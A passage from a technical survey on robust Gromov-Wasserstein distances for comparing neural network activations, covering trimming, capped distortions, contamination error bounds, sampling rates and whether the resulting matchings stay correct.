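Chhoa and colleagues compute the distance by running the existing partial solver repeatedly, each time halving the interval that contains the crossing. Ten runs locate the crossing to within 0.001, assuming each run finds the best matching. In a test on circles and ellipses, each with 100 points plus 5 to 100 noise points, the new distance grouped the shapes by type more consistently than GW did.

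### Limiting distortions instead of mass

Chakrabarty, Basu and Das (2024), in *On Robust Cross Domain Alignment*, argue that trimming, a method borrowed from ordinary transport, does not suit every comparison across spaces. Removing a point also removes its distances to all the others, which may carry information that the alignment needs. Trimming also discards mass from both spaces, although often only one is contaminated. Some tasks, such as translating images between styles, require a match for every point.

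Their first alternative, Tukey GW, keeps the full matching but caps each distortion at a threshold c. In the four-point example with p = 2 and c = 5, every distance to the outlier contributes 5² = 25, whichever point the outlier is matched to. The outlier therefore no longer affects which matching is optimal, and the optimal matching is the correct one, including the pair 4-d that trimming drops. The distance falls from 58.9 to 3.1. This strongly supports their argument, because two networks that process the same inputs can contain pairs like 4-d.

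Their second alternative, which they call locally robust, caps the distances within each network before comparing them. It never gives a larger value than the first, but it is less successful in this example. If we replace every distance above 5 with 5, the GW distance drops to 1.3, but the best matching is still wrong. The outlier now looks like a point at distance 5 from the rest, so it fits a or c better than it fits d.

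Capping the distortions makes the computation slower, because the usual N³ shortcut relies on expanding the squared distortion, and a capped square does not expand that way. Computing each table of matching penalties directly takes N⁴ operations. A low threshold also treats moderate and severe errors alike. Chakrabarty and colleagues propose choosing the threshold from the data.

Their third approach regularises the matching with "clean" proxy distributions, and they use it to translate images of handwritten digits when the source images are contaminated. It resembles Kong and colleagues' reweighting but aims for a map that gives each point a definite partner.

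### Choosing between the versions

Each version has a setting that depends on either the amount of contamination or the size of ordinary distortions. The guarantees in the table apply to the distance and assume that the solver finds the global optimum.

| Version | What the user sets | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial GW, fixed share | Trimmed fraction ε | Error bounds for a known level of contamination | About N³ log N per step |
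| Partial GW, penalized | Price λ of unmatched mass | A metric for fixed λ | About the same |
| Unbalanced GW | Penalty weight ρ and temperature τ | 1% outliers in one network raise the value by at most about 0.02ρ | N³ per price table, plus Sinkhorn steps |
| Robust GW | Radius r, penalty weight ρ and step sizes | 1% outliers in one network raise the value by at most about 0.01ρ | 4 to 5 times faster than unbalanced GW on proteins and enzymes, half as fast on synthetic graphs |
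| Chhoa and colleagues' distance | Exchange rate k | A metric that changes by at most the contaminated fraction | About ten partial GW runs |
| Tukey GW | Threshold c | No distortion counts for more than c | Up to N⁴ per price table |

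## How much contamination can the partial distance tolerate?

Kong and colleagues' bound limits only how far outliers can raise the value. For partial transport with a fixed share of the mass, Gong and colleagues bound the error in both directions. They prove this for squared distances (p = q = 2), so the GW distance and its errors have units of squared length.

Suppose we want the GW distance between two clean clouds of activations but have only contaminated copies, in which an adversary has changed up to a fraction ε of each cloud. We estimate that distance with the partial distance between the contaminated clouds, trimming the same fraction ε. Like the guarantees for the other versions, the bound covers the distance, not the matching, and assumes the solver finds the global optimum.

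### Worst-case and minimax risk

The worst-case risk of a method is the largest error that an adversary can force on it by choosing both the clean clouds and the changes to them. This risk would be infinite for every method if any clean cloud were allowed, because a few clean activations could lie arbitrarily far out and look exactly like outliers. Gong and colleagues therefore consider only clean clouds in which the average of ‖x‖ᵏ over the activations x is at most σᵏ. Here σ sets the scale, and a larger k requires lighter tails. As k grows, the condition approaches a limit of σ on the length of every activation.

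The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any method can achieve. Gong and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 0.33 and k of at least 4, the minimax risk and the worst-case risk of the partial distance are both

σ² · ε^(1/2 − 2/k),

up to a constant factor. No other method can therefore improve on the partial distance by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Because the theorem leaves the constant unspecified, it shows how the error grows with ε but does not give an error bar for a particular comparison.

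The table gives the factor that multiplies σ².

| Contamination ε | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | Very large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

With k = 4, reducing the contamination does not improve the guarantee. The GW distance between two clouds in this family is at most 8σ², so a method that always returned 4σ², regardless of the data, would be off by at most 4σ². Heavy tails can thus remove the benefit of trimming, at least in the worst case.

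This matters for language models, where first tokens can have extremely long activations even in clean data. Suppose 1 percent of the activations come from first tokens and have length 300, and the rest have length 1. If we count the first tokens as clean data, σ² is about 300² · 0.01^(2/k), and the bound at 1 percent contamination is 300² · 0.1 = 9,000 for every k. If we count them as the contamination, the clean activations all have length 1, and the bound for large k is about 0.1. The partial distance is the same in both cases. It estimates the distance without the first tokens well, but may estimate the distance with them very poorly.

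### Width and the size of the guarantee

The bound depends on the layer's width if σ limits the spread in each direction instead of the overall length. For sub-Gaussian clouds, whose tails in every direction are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Gong and colleagues obtain a risk of order σ²(d + log(1/ε))√ε in d dimensions. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, this is about 410σ².

If the spread is close to σ in every direction, the squared distance between two activations is typically about 8,000σ², but it hardly varies in so many dimensions. For two clouds that resemble Gaussian noise with this spread, even the fully spread-out matching has a root mean square distortion of only 256σ². An error of 410σ² exceeds that, so the guarantee is empty for them. It can be more useful when a few directions account for most of the variance, as in the middle layers that Li and Subramani measured,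 because distances then vary much more relative to their average.

### Trimmed fractions add up

The proof of the upper bound needs a substitute for the triangle inequality, which the partial distance with a fixed ε violates. Gong and colleagues give an example with three clouds on a line. With ε = 0.01, the clouds are:

- X, with all its mass at 0
- Y, with 99 percent at 0 and 1 percent at 1
- Z, with 98 percent at 0, 1 percent at 1 and 1 percent at 2.

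Trimming 1 percent makes X and Y agree exactly, and likewise Y and Z, so both of those partial distances are 0. But between X and Z, the best we can do is trim the mass at 2, which leaves the mass at 1 and gives a partial distance of √(2 · 0.98 · 0.01) = 0.14.

If we trim 2 percent between X and Z, the distance falls to 0. Gong and colleagues prove that this works in general. Writing the trimmed fraction as a superscript, they show that

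GW^(ε+δ)(X, Z) ≤ GW^ε(X, Y) + GW^δ(Y, Z).

To prove it, they join the best partial matching from X to Y with the best one from Y to Z. The first leaves a fraction ε of Y unmatched and the second leaves δ, so at least 1 − ε − δ of Y's mass is matched to both X and Z. Joining the two matchings along this mass gives a partial matching from X to Z, and the ordinary triangle inequality bounds its distortion.

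### From the inequality to an error bound

We can now go from clean network A to clean network B in three steps: from clean A to contaminated A, from there to contaminated B, and from there to clean B. Each step trims ε, so the whole route trims 3ε. The first and last steps have length 0, because trimming ε is enough to make a cloud agree with its contaminated version. This leaves

GW^(3ε)(clean A, clean B) ≤ GW^ε(contaminated A, contaminated B).

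With 1 percent contamination, our estimate is thus at least the distance we would get by trimming 3 percent from the clean networks.

The remaining question is how much trimming clean activations can lower the distance. Gong and colleagues answer it with resilience. The resilience of a cloud at level ε, written ρ(ε), is the largest GW distance between the cloud and what remains of it after someone deletes a fraction ε of its mass and rescales the rest to a total of 1. A cloud with a small ρ(ε) has no small group of activations that determines its geometry. The estimate can then fall below the clean distance by at most

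ρ_A(3ε) + ρ_B(3ε) + 3ε · GW(clean A, clean B).

The last term arises because matching only 1 − 3ε of the mass shrinks the distance by that factor.

The bound in the opposite direction holds because each contaminated cloud still contains at least 1 − ε of its clean mass. The solver can match these clean portions, so the estimate can exceed the clean distance by at most ρ_A(ε) + ρ_B(ε).

Even with the right ε, the estimate can be too high. Suppose two identical networks process the same 1,000 inputs, and ten activations in each network become distant outliers, with no input affected in both. Trimming 1 percent can remove all the outliers, but only 980 of the 990 clean activations left in each network still have their true partner in the other. The partial distance is therefore generally positive, although the clean distance is 0.

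Resilience follows from the moment condition, which limits the damage that deleting a fraction ε of the activations can do. Deleting the longest activations does the most damage, and with squared distances the damage depends on the fourth power of their length. By Hölder's inequality, a fraction ε of the activations can contribute at most σ⁴ε^(1 − 4/k) to the average fourth power of the length. Taking the square root gives σ²ε^(1/2 − 2/k), the rate in the theorem.

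### Why no method can do much better

For the lower bound, Gong and colleagues construct two situations that no method can tell apart. Both produce the data from the earlier example, in which all of one network's activations coincide, and all of the other's coincide except for a fraction ε at distance a from the rest. In the first situation, the data are clean and the true GW distance is √(2ε(1 − ε)) · a². In the second, an adversary has moved the outlying activations and the true distance is 0.

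The distance a can be as large as σ/ε^(1/k) before the cloud violates the moment condition. For σ = 1, k = 8 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.78, so the true distance is either 0.44 or 0. Any method must return the same value in both cases, so its largest error is at least 0.22, which it achieves by returning 0.22. The partial distance returns 0, so its largest error here is 0.44, twice the minimum. For k = 4, a can be as large as 3.16, and the minimum rises to 0.70.

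With plain distances (q = 1), the unavoidable error in this construction is of order σε^(1/2 − 1/k). At 1 percent contamination and k = 4, the factor in ε is 0.32, compared with 1 for squared distances. Heavy tails affect plain distances less in this example, but Gong and colleagues prove their upper bound only for squared ones.

### The breakdown point of one third

The partial distance gives no meaningful guarantee once the contamination reaches one third. Suppose two layers of equal width each have 900 activations. An adversary replaces 300 activations in network A with copies of 300 from network B, then replaces 300 of B's other activations with copies of 300 that remain in A. Both clouds now contain the same 600 points, 300 from each network. Trimming the other 300 points from each cloud leaves two identical clouds, so the partial distance is 0, no matter how different the clean networks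 were.

The guarantee weakens well before the breakdown point. The term 3ε · GW lets the estimate fall short of the true distance by up to 3 percent at 1 percent contamination, 30 percent at 10 percent and 90 percent at 30 percent, and the resilience terms add to this allowance. Extreme first tokens make up 1 percent of the tokens in 100-token passages, which is far below the breakdown point, and heavy tails limit the accuracy much sooner.

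A second estimator tolerates any contamination fraction ε below one half. It replaces each contaminated cloud with the closest distribution, in TV distance, that satisfies the assumption about clean data, then computes the ordinary GW distance between the two replacements. The clean cloud satisfies the assumption and lies within ε of the contaminated cloud, so the replacement also lies within ε of the contaminated cloud. The replacement is therefore within 2ε of the clean cloud, which is enough for the argument to work if 2ε is below 1. When ε is one half, an adversary can turn either of two clean clouds into the same equal mixture of both, so no method can tell which cloud the mixture came from.

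Gong and colleagues say that the higher breakdown point requires a harder optimisation. For the bounded-moment family, we can find the replacement simply by moving the activations with the largest norms to the origin until the average of ‖x‖ᵏ falls to σᵏ. Families that restrict the spread in every direction generally require a harder search.

### When the contamination level is unknown

The partial distance requires a value for ε, and the replacement method requires one for σ instead. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2023), in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, point out for ordinary transport that not needing ε is an advantage of the replacement method.

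When the contamination level is unknown, trimming slightly too much is safer than trimming too little. A cloud with 1 percent contamination also falls within a 2 percent budget, so the theorem still holds with ε = 0.02. Trimming too little can leave an arbitrarily large error. In the same example, where 1 percent of the points are outliers at distance 100, trimming half a percent removes half the outliers but lowers the distance only from 1,407 to 995, while trimming the full 1 percent lowers it to 0.

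### Estimating from a finite sample

So far we have treated each cloud as a complete distribution, but in practice we have n activations from each network, and the adversary replaces up to εn of them. Gong and colleagues show that the error is then at most of the order of the contamination error plus a sampling error. The sampling error is the average GW distance between a clean distribution and a clean sample from it, and it is at most of order σ²n^(−1/d) when the dimension d is above 8 and k is above 4.

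For a layer with d = 4,096 neurons, n^(−1/d) is about 0.997 at a million activations. Reducing it to 1/2 would take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ activations, which is a number with more than 1,200 digits. Nietert and colleagues note that this kind of rate is vacuous once d exceeds roughly log n, which is about 14 for a million points.

The rate is slow even without trimming. Zhang, Goldfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, derived the first sampling rates for clean data and found that the error in the squared GW distance falls as n^(−2/d) when d, the smaller of the two dimensions, exceeds 4. For a million points in 4,096 dimensions, that factor is 0.993. Leung, Okada and Wong (2026), in *The Rate of Convergence of Empirical (p, q)-Gromov–Wasserstein Distances*, extend the result to unsquared distances and other exponents. The power q applied to the distances doesn't affect the rate, but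 averaging absolute distortions (p = 1) instead of squared ones slows it to n^(−1/d) in high dimensions.

Kato and Wang (2025) prove in *Convergence of empirical Gromov-Wasserstein distance* that no estimator can improve on the clean-data rate by more than a logarithmic factor for all clouds in a ball, so a substantially faster rate requires further assumptions about the data. They also show that heavy tails slow convergence even without contamination. With squared distances, the GW distance depends on the average fourth power of the activations' lengths. If the lengths have an infinite eighth moment, the sample average of these fourth powers is unreliable, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in one dimension.

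However, the sampling error is irrelevant to many comparisons of networks. If a researcher only wants to compare two networks on a particular list of 1,000 inputs, we can treat the clean activations for those inputs as the clean distribution in Gong and colleagues' argument, and only the contamination error remains. The sampling error matters when the result should also hold for inputs outside the list.

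The clean-data theorems also assume that the two samples are independent, but two networks usually process the same inputs. Shared inputs can make the sampling error much smaller than the rate suggests. For example, if one network's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, the GW distance on shared inputs is 0 for every sample size n, while on independent samples it is generally positive.

### What low intrinsic dimension could change

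Activations may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons; the surface's number of dimensions is called their intrinsic dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of 5 to 38 for layers with 768 to 4,096 neurons. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the highest estimate for each of six models is about 19 to 22. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also reports values orders of magnitude below the number of neurons.

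Gong and colleagues bound the sampling error by an ordinary Wasserstein distance between the clean distribution and its sample. According to Nietert and colleagues, the rate for that distance depends on a version of the intrinsic dimension when it is lower than the number of coordinates. The intrinsic dimension should therefore be able to replace the number of coordinates in the GW bound too. Leung and colleagues prove a related result directly for clean GW distances, but with distances measured along the surface instead of straight through the surrounding space. The table shows how much n^(−1/d) would improve with the lower dimension.

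| Dimension d | 1,000 activations | 1,000,000 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 38 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 4,096 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

With 20 dimensions, more data at least makes a visible difference, but reducing the factor to 0.1 would still take 10²⁰ activations.

The low estimates may also be wrong. They come from methods that compare the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that these methods underestimate the true dimension, and that the bias grows drastically as the dimension rises. The estimates also typically increase over a network's early layers, although the true dimension cannot increase if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not even track changes in the true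 dimension from layer to layer.

A more direct check is to split one network's activations at random into two halves and compute the GW distance between them. The two halves come from the same distribution, so a large distance indicates that either the sampling error is large or the solver found a poor solution.

### Why the larger network sets the error

For clean data, how fast the sampling error shrinks depends on the smaller of the two dimensions. For example, if all of network B's activations coincide, the squared GW distance is the average fourth power of the distances within network A. Estimating this average from n samples gives an error of order 1/√n, however many neurons A has, provided the tails are light enough. Kato and Wang prove the same rate whenever one distribution has finitely many points and the other has a finite eighth moment.

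Contamination removes this advantage. In the same example, an adversary can move 1 percent of A's activations as far out as the assumptions about A allow, however simple B is. Gong and colleagues prove that the contamination error scales with the larger of the two networks' individual errors. If the layers have 768 and 4,096 neurons and the same σ in every direction, the wider layer determines the error under the sub-Gaussian bound, making it about five times the error for two layers of 768 neurons.

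Gong and colleagues' bound on the sampling error also depends on the larger dimension, but this may be a limitation of the proof. The proof compares each network with its own sample and adds the two errors, so the error for the higher-dimensional network dominates. Leung and colleagues avoid this for clean data by moving from the full distributions to the samples in many small steps and using ordinary transport theory at each step. Gong and colleagues leave open whether a different argument could improve the bound for contaminated data.

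### Ordinary partial transport is less accurate

Nietert and colleagues study the same question for ordinary transport, using the partial Wasserstein distance to estimate the clean Wasserstein distance. The breakdown point is again one third. The error again consists of resilience terms, sampling terms and a term proportional to the true distance, but here the last term can dominate.

Suppose two clouds are each about 1 unit across and lie 1,000 units apart, so the average transport distance between them is about 1,000. An adversary moves 1 percent of each cloud into the other. Trimming 1 percent leaves 0.99 of the mass to match, of which 0.02 can stay in place and 0.97 has to cross the gap. The partial distance is therefore about 970, an error of about 30, and the error grows in proportion to the gap. Estimating each clean cloud first and then measuring the distance between the estimates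 avoids this, because the error then depends on the spread of the clouds and not on the gap.

The GW distance does not have this problem, because moving a whole cloud leaves its internal distances unchanged. If two clouds each satisfy the moment condition around their own centre, their GW distance is at most 8σ², wherever those centres are. The term 3ε · GW is therefore at most 24εσ², which shrinks faster than the resilience terms as ε falls. The partial distance thus achieves the minimax rate for GW, while for ordinary transport it does so only if both clouds have bounded moments around the same point.

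A difference in scale between the two networks still loosens the error bound. If one network's activations are ten times as long as the other's, σ has to be large enough for the longer ones, and the bound is 100 times what it would be if both networks' activations had the smaller scale.

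## Does the matching stay correct, or only the distance?

The contamination bounds limit the error in the distance. Gong and colleagues don't address the matching, which can be wrong even when the distance is accurate.

Suppose two networks represent 1,000 inputs identically: 495 cats, 495 dogs and 10 cars. Each category forms a cluster so tight that we can ignore the distances within it. The distance is 10 between cats and dogs, 8 between cars and dogs, and 12 between cars and cats. With p = 2 and q = 1, the correct full matching has a cost of 0. Swapping the cats and the dogs has a cost of 0.32, because it pairs distances of 8 with distances of 12.

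If we now trim 1 percent, the solver can leave out the ten cars in each network. The swapped matching and the correct one then both have a cost of 0, so the partial distance is exactly right even if the solver matches every cat to a dog. The data contain no outliers, and this error is possible only because trimming can discard the few inputs that break the symmetry.

### When several matchings fit almost equally well

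Suppose the correct matching has cost c and the best seriously wrong one has cost c + Δ. If contamination changes the cost of every matching by at most η, the lowest cost also changes by at most η, so the distance stays accurate when η is small. But the wrong matching can end up with the lower cost once 2η exceeds Δ. In a nearly symmetric cloud of activations, Δ is close to 0, so even slight contamination can change which matching has the lowest cost.

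Related problems show the same gap. *On the Wasserstein alignment problem* (2025) studies how to transform one cloud to bring it as close as possible to another. The smallest achievable distance is stable under small changes to the clouds, but the best transformation can change abruptly. *On the existence of Monge maps for the Gromov-Wasserstein problem* (2022) finds the same abrupt changes for GW, even when all the points lie on a line. As two symmetric clouds become more blurred, the best matching switches between one that keeps or reverses the order of the points and one that does neither. At the switch, at least three matchings should be equally good.

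Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, measured how often near-symmetry ruins a GW matching in vision models. They took 93 representations from the layers of 12 models and split the neurons of each representation into two halves. Both halves process the same colours, so the true pairs are known and there is almost no noise. They call a matching catastrophic if at least half the colours land more than a quarter of the set's diameter from their true position.

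With nine evenly spaced hues, 75.3 percent of the matchings were catastrophic and 8.6 percent were entirely correct. With the same models, layers and solver, but nine colours that Xu and Kanan chose to avoid symmetry, 2.2 percent were catastrophic and 52.7 percent were entirely correct. Nine colours drawn at random gave 15.1 percent catastrophic matchings, so avoiding a regular design removes most of them even without choosing the colours deliberately.

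More restarts help only if the solver is getting stuck. When Xu and Kanan raised the number of restarts from 5 to 320, the share of perfect matchings between people's similarity judgments of the nine hues rose from 62 to 100 percent. For an artificial, perfectly regular ring of nine colours, the average displacement hardly changed, from 0.638 to 0.623. The solver found a matching with an objective value of zero every time, but it was usually a rotated or mirrored version of the true one. If restarts end at different objective values, the solver is getting stuck, but if they end at the same value with different matchings, the geometry is ambiguous.

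A larger set of inputs can remove large errors but introduce small ones. In a published set of 93 colours, no matching was catastrophic, but every matching swapped at least one pair of nearly identical colours. Trimming doesn't prevent these swaps, because it removes points that fit badly, and near-duplicates fit well in either order. Xu and Kanan did not test whether ordinary sets of images or texts are symmetric enough to cause serious errors in matching two models.

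### What theory guarantees about the matching

Li and Chen (2026), in *Quantitative Stability and Sample Complexity for Regularized Gromov–Wasserstein Distance*, prove that the matching is stable under small shifts if the regularization is strong enough to make the best matching unique. For the entropic version, measured with the average distance moved, the change in the matching is at most a constant times the square root of the shift. Reducing the shift a hundredfold reduces this bound only tenfold. Entropic regularization this strong also blurs the matching, but Li and Chen cover other regularizers that still allow sharp matchings.

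The result offers little protection against outliers because its bound grows with their distance. Moving 1 percent of the activations by 100 units counts as much as moving all of them by 1 unit.

If every point is noisy but none is an outlier, the matching can stay correct under heavy noise. *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* (2026) studies a random point cloud and a noisy, reordered copy. It looks for the order of the points that makes the two tables of inner products agree best, a problem closely related to GW. With many points and many dimensions, the best order is exactly the true one with high probability, even if the noise outweighs the signal. This result requires a search over all orders and relies on random clouds having no near-symmetries.

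*Robust Graph Matching when Nodes are Corrupt* (Ameen and Hajek, 2023) is closer to this question because it analyses the matching itself under contamination. It studies how to match two correlated random graphs after an adversary has rewired some nodes. A rewired node resembles an outlying activation, since all its relations to other nodes can change.

If the rewiring is random, no method can match the corrupted nodes better than guessing. But one method matches almost all the other nodes correctly and leaves the corrupted ones out. It takes the largest matching in which every matched node shares at least k connections with other matched nodes. The value of k depends only on the size of the graph, so the method can be used without knowing how many nodes are corrupted.

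If the adversary sees the graphs and rewires nodes at will, no method can return a sizeable set of pairs that are all correct. With 1 percent of the nodes corrupted in one graph, the adversary can make almost 0.5 percent of the returned pairs wrong. But if the graphs were identical before the corruption and have enough connections, the full matching with the most shared connections is still guaranteed to get nearly 98 percent of the nodes right. The guarantee falls to about 77 percent at 10 percent corruption, and there is no guarantee at 25 percent.

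These guarantees do not carry over directly to GW. A connection is either present or absent, which limits how much one corrupted node can affect the total, but an outlying activation's effect is not limited in this way. Practical algorithms also appear to fall short of these limits in Ameen and Hajek's simulations.

### Partial soft matching, the closest experiment on networks

There appears to be no published experiment that contaminates the activations of two networks, aligns them with partial GW and counts the correct pairs. The closest one matches neurons instead of inputs and uses ordinary partial optimal transport.

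The motivation for this question goes back at least to *Convergent Learning* (2015), which matched the neurons of separately trained image networks one-to-one. Most well-correlated neurons had the same match with or without the one-to-one rule. But if only five of six similar filters in one network have counterparts in the other, the rule pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) lets such neurons stay unmatched. Like the soft-matching distance, its method compares neurons directly by their responses to the same inputs, but it matches only a share s of the mass. The score is the correlation between matched neurons.

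The first test used two simulated populations of 120 and 190 neurons. In each, 100 neurons carried signal and had a counterpart in the other population, and the rest were noise. Full soft matching had to use the noise neurons, while the partial version discarded them. An automatic rule set the regularization to 90/190, or 0.47, the share of noise neurons in the larger population. If this is the fraction trimmed, the remaining 100/190 is just enough to match all of that population's signal neurons.

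A second simulation tested which of two models is closer to a reference population of 100 neurons. Model A contains counterparts of all 100, plus 60 noise neurons. Model B has 100 neurons, 80 of which have counterparts in the reference population.

| Method | Score for model A | Score for model B | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 | B |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 | A |

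Kapoor and colleagues count A as correct because it shares more neurons with the reference. Full matching picks B because A's noise neurons lower its score. The partial scores also seem to leave out some true pairs. If the noise neurons add nothing to the full scores, the true pairs have an average correlation of at most about 0.54 in A and 0.52 in B. The partial scores are well above these limits, so they probably cover only the better-matched pairs. Trimming the weaker pairs can raise a score even without noise neurons.

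Kapoor and colleagues then matched neurons between two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different random starts. Neurons in real networks have no known true pairs, so they compared partial matching with a brute-force method that removes one neuron at a time and recomputes the full matching after each removal. Dropping the neurons that partial matching left out gave nearly the same alignment scores as the brute-force method, with far less computation. Ranking neurons by their correlation under a single full matching did much worse. This shows that partial matching is a good shortcut for raising the alignment score, but not that its pairs are correct, because the evaluation used the same kind of score.

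Images synthesised to activate a neuron as strongly as possible provide more independent evidence. The two neurons' images looked nearly identical for pairs in the best-matched 10 percent and clearly different for pairs in the worst-matched 10 percent. Randomly rotating one network's activations also lowered the score at every trimmed fraction, so the best-matched neurons correspond on individual axes and not only in overall geometry.

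Brain scans allowed a partial check of the pairs themselves. Kapoor and colleagues matched voxels, the small volumes that a scanner records, between two people who had viewed the same images. Each test pooled voxels from two visual regions, and precision was the share of matched voxels whose partner lay in the corresponding region. Random matching would score about half if the regions were equally large. The last column shows results for a simpler filter, which removes voxels that respond inconsistently to repeated images (a noise ceiling below 0.3) and then matches all the rest. The share of voxels kept is in brackets.

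| Regions | Full matching | Partial matching | Simple filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1v and V1d | 0.839 | 0.905 (76%) | 0.855 (94%) |
| V1d and V2v | 0.881 | 0.971 (71%) | 0.906 (89%) |
| V1d and V3d | 0.803 | 0.878 (76%) | 0.828 (92%) |
| V2d and V3v | 0.833 | 0.971 (42%) | 0.863 (88%) |
| Average of the other 11 pairs | 0.786 | 0.796 (98%) | 0.806 (89%) |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.800 | 0.832 (90%) | 0.821 (90%) |

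Partial matching improved precision for all 15 pairs of regions, but most of the gain came from the four pairs in the table that lost many voxels. The simple filter did better in eight of the 15 pairs, worse in six and equally well in one. But it needs repeated recordings, and has no obvious equivalent for a network that always gives the same response to the same input.

Precision also doesn't count the voxels that trimming leaves unmatched. For V2d and V3v, partial matching placed about 41% of all voxels in the right region, compared with 83% for full matching. Full matching is therefore more useful for transferring a label to every voxel, despite its lower precision.

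Pairing individual units may also be too strict for some comparisons. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), full soft matching predicted responses poorly even between corresponding layers, and gave layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4. Trimming could remove units without counterparts if they were a minority, but it would not help if most units had none.

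Partial soft matching is also an easier problem than partial GW. Its cost for pairing two neurons depends only on those two, so a standard solver finds the global optimum, and an outlier cannot change the cost of the other pairs. Partial GW has neither advantage. Good results for partial soft matching are therefore encouraging but indirect evidence for partial GW.

### Choosing the trimmed fraction

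Kapoor and colleagues choose the trimmed fraction with an L-curve. They compute the matching for a series of trimmed fractions, plot the cost against the fraction, and pick the point where the curve bends most sharply. With evenly spaced fractions, the bend at step i is

costᵢ₊₁ − 2 costᵢ + costᵢ₋₁.

The cost should fall steeply while trimming removes noise neurons and more slowly once only good matches remain. In the four-point example, the partial GW cost reaches 0 at ε = 0.25, the outlier's share of the mass, and stays at 0 beyond it, so the cost curve bends most sharply at that value.

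If match quality declines gradually, the curve has no clear bend, and the rule's choice depends on small irregularities. The rule then often picks a value near one end of the range. This may have happened with the brain data, where the rule kept at least 95 percent of the voxels in 11 of the 15 pairs of regions. Kapoor and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic whose generality is unclear.

The partial GW objective sums distortion over pairs of matches, so if the average squared distortion between clean matches is v, keeping a share s of the mass gives a value of about v·s². The plot of this value against s curves upward everywhere, even without outliers. Dividing the value by s² makes the plot flat for clean data and leaves the rise that outliers cause. Each point also comes from a separate run of the solver, so one run that stops at a poor local minimum can create a false bend.

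A similar rule has a proven guarantee when the two clouds share coordinates. In *Matching Map Recovery with an Unknown Number of Outliers*, Minasyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2022) increase the number of matched pairs one at a time and stop when the next pair adds much more to the cost than noise would explain. If different inputs are far enough apart, this recovers exactly the true pairs with high probability, even though the number of outliers is unknown.

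Minasyan and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the pairs left after trimming too much are all correct with high probability if different inputs are far enough apart. For 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions and a 95 percent guarantee, the required separation is about 66 times the noise in one coordinate. Noise alone separates the two copies of an input by about 64 times the noise in one coordinate, so the requirement is demanding but not unreasonable.

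Trimming too much in GW can make the matching wrong. Trimming just 1 percent can be enough to let cats and dogs swap without increasing the distance, and in the four-point example, trimming half the mass allowed matchings in which every pair was wrong. When matched points share coordinates, each can be recognised by its own position, but GW uses only a point's distances to other points, and trimming removes some of those points.

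No single fraction is clearly right, so a researcher can report results over a range, such as 0 to 10 percent. Kapoor and colleagues suggest summarizing the results by the area under the curve, but listing which pairs change is more informative for the matching. A point's match is unreliable if its partner changes between 1 and 2 percent, but a partner that stays the same may still be wrong, because a symmetric error can persist at every fraction. If both networks processed the same inputs, the researcher can also plot the share of true pairs recovered alongside the share of points kept, but should not use this plot to pick the fraction.

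Another option avoids the fraction. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps a pair of neurons from two models only if each is the other's most similar neuron. The same filter could work on a GW matching by keeping a pair only if its entry is the largest in both its row and its column. But the filter would run after the alignment, so it could not correct errors that outliers had already caused in the other pairs.

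### Which outliers trimming can remove

**Isolated outliers** are the easiest case, but the matching may need more trimming than the distance. In the earlier example, two identical networks have 1,000 inputs and ten outliers each, all on different inputs. Trimming 1 percent removes the outliers but leaves ten clean activations in each network whose true matches were trimmed. The solver still has to match these, so at least ten of the 990 pairs are wrong. Trimming 2 percent removes them too, and the remaining 980 pairs can all be correct. When the outliers fall on different inputs, the right fraction to trim for the matching is therefore the sum of the two networks' contamination levels.

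Trimming can remove genuine inputs that are hard to match before it removes mild outliers. Suppose the two networks represent ten photographs of ships differently, so that distances to the ships differ by 3, while distances to ten slightly corrupted activations differ by 2. If all the true pairs are matched, trimming 1 percent removes the ships first and keeps the corrupted activations. The ships may be exactly what the researcher wanted to find, so it is worth inspecting the unmatched points before discarding them as noise.

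**Outliers that both networks share** can survive trimming because they match each other well. This is less likely with squared distances, which magnify small differences between long distances. If a first token is 300.1 from another token in one network and 300.2 in the other, the distortion is 0.1 with plain distances but 60 with squared ones, which can cause the first token to be trimmed early. Switching from squared to plain distances may therefore change which activations stay in the matching.

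An alignment can keep shared outliers and still match them incorrectly. First-token activations are nearly the same in every passage, so a cloud with ten passages has ten first tokens in almost the same place. Swapping their matches barely changes the Gromov-Wasserstein objective. If the solver matches them in random order, on average only one of the ten is matched to the first token of its own passage.

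Trimming can't fix outlier dimensions because they affect the whole cloud, not just a few points. For example, a normally distributed coordinate might account for half of the mean squared distance. Trimming the 1 percent of activations with the most extreme values in that coordinate lowers its share only to 48 percent, and trimming 10 percent lowers it to 38 percent.

If such a coordinate dominates both networks, each cloud of points lies close to a line. If the points are also spread symmetrically along that line, reversing their order nearly preserves every distance, so an outlier dimension can also make the matching ambiguous.

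The remedy is to change the distances before matching, for example by scaling every coordinate to the same standard deviation. This limits the dominant coordinate's influence without discarding it. But the result depends on the choice of axes, so rotating a network's activations can change the GW distance.

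## What if an adversary chooses the perturbations?

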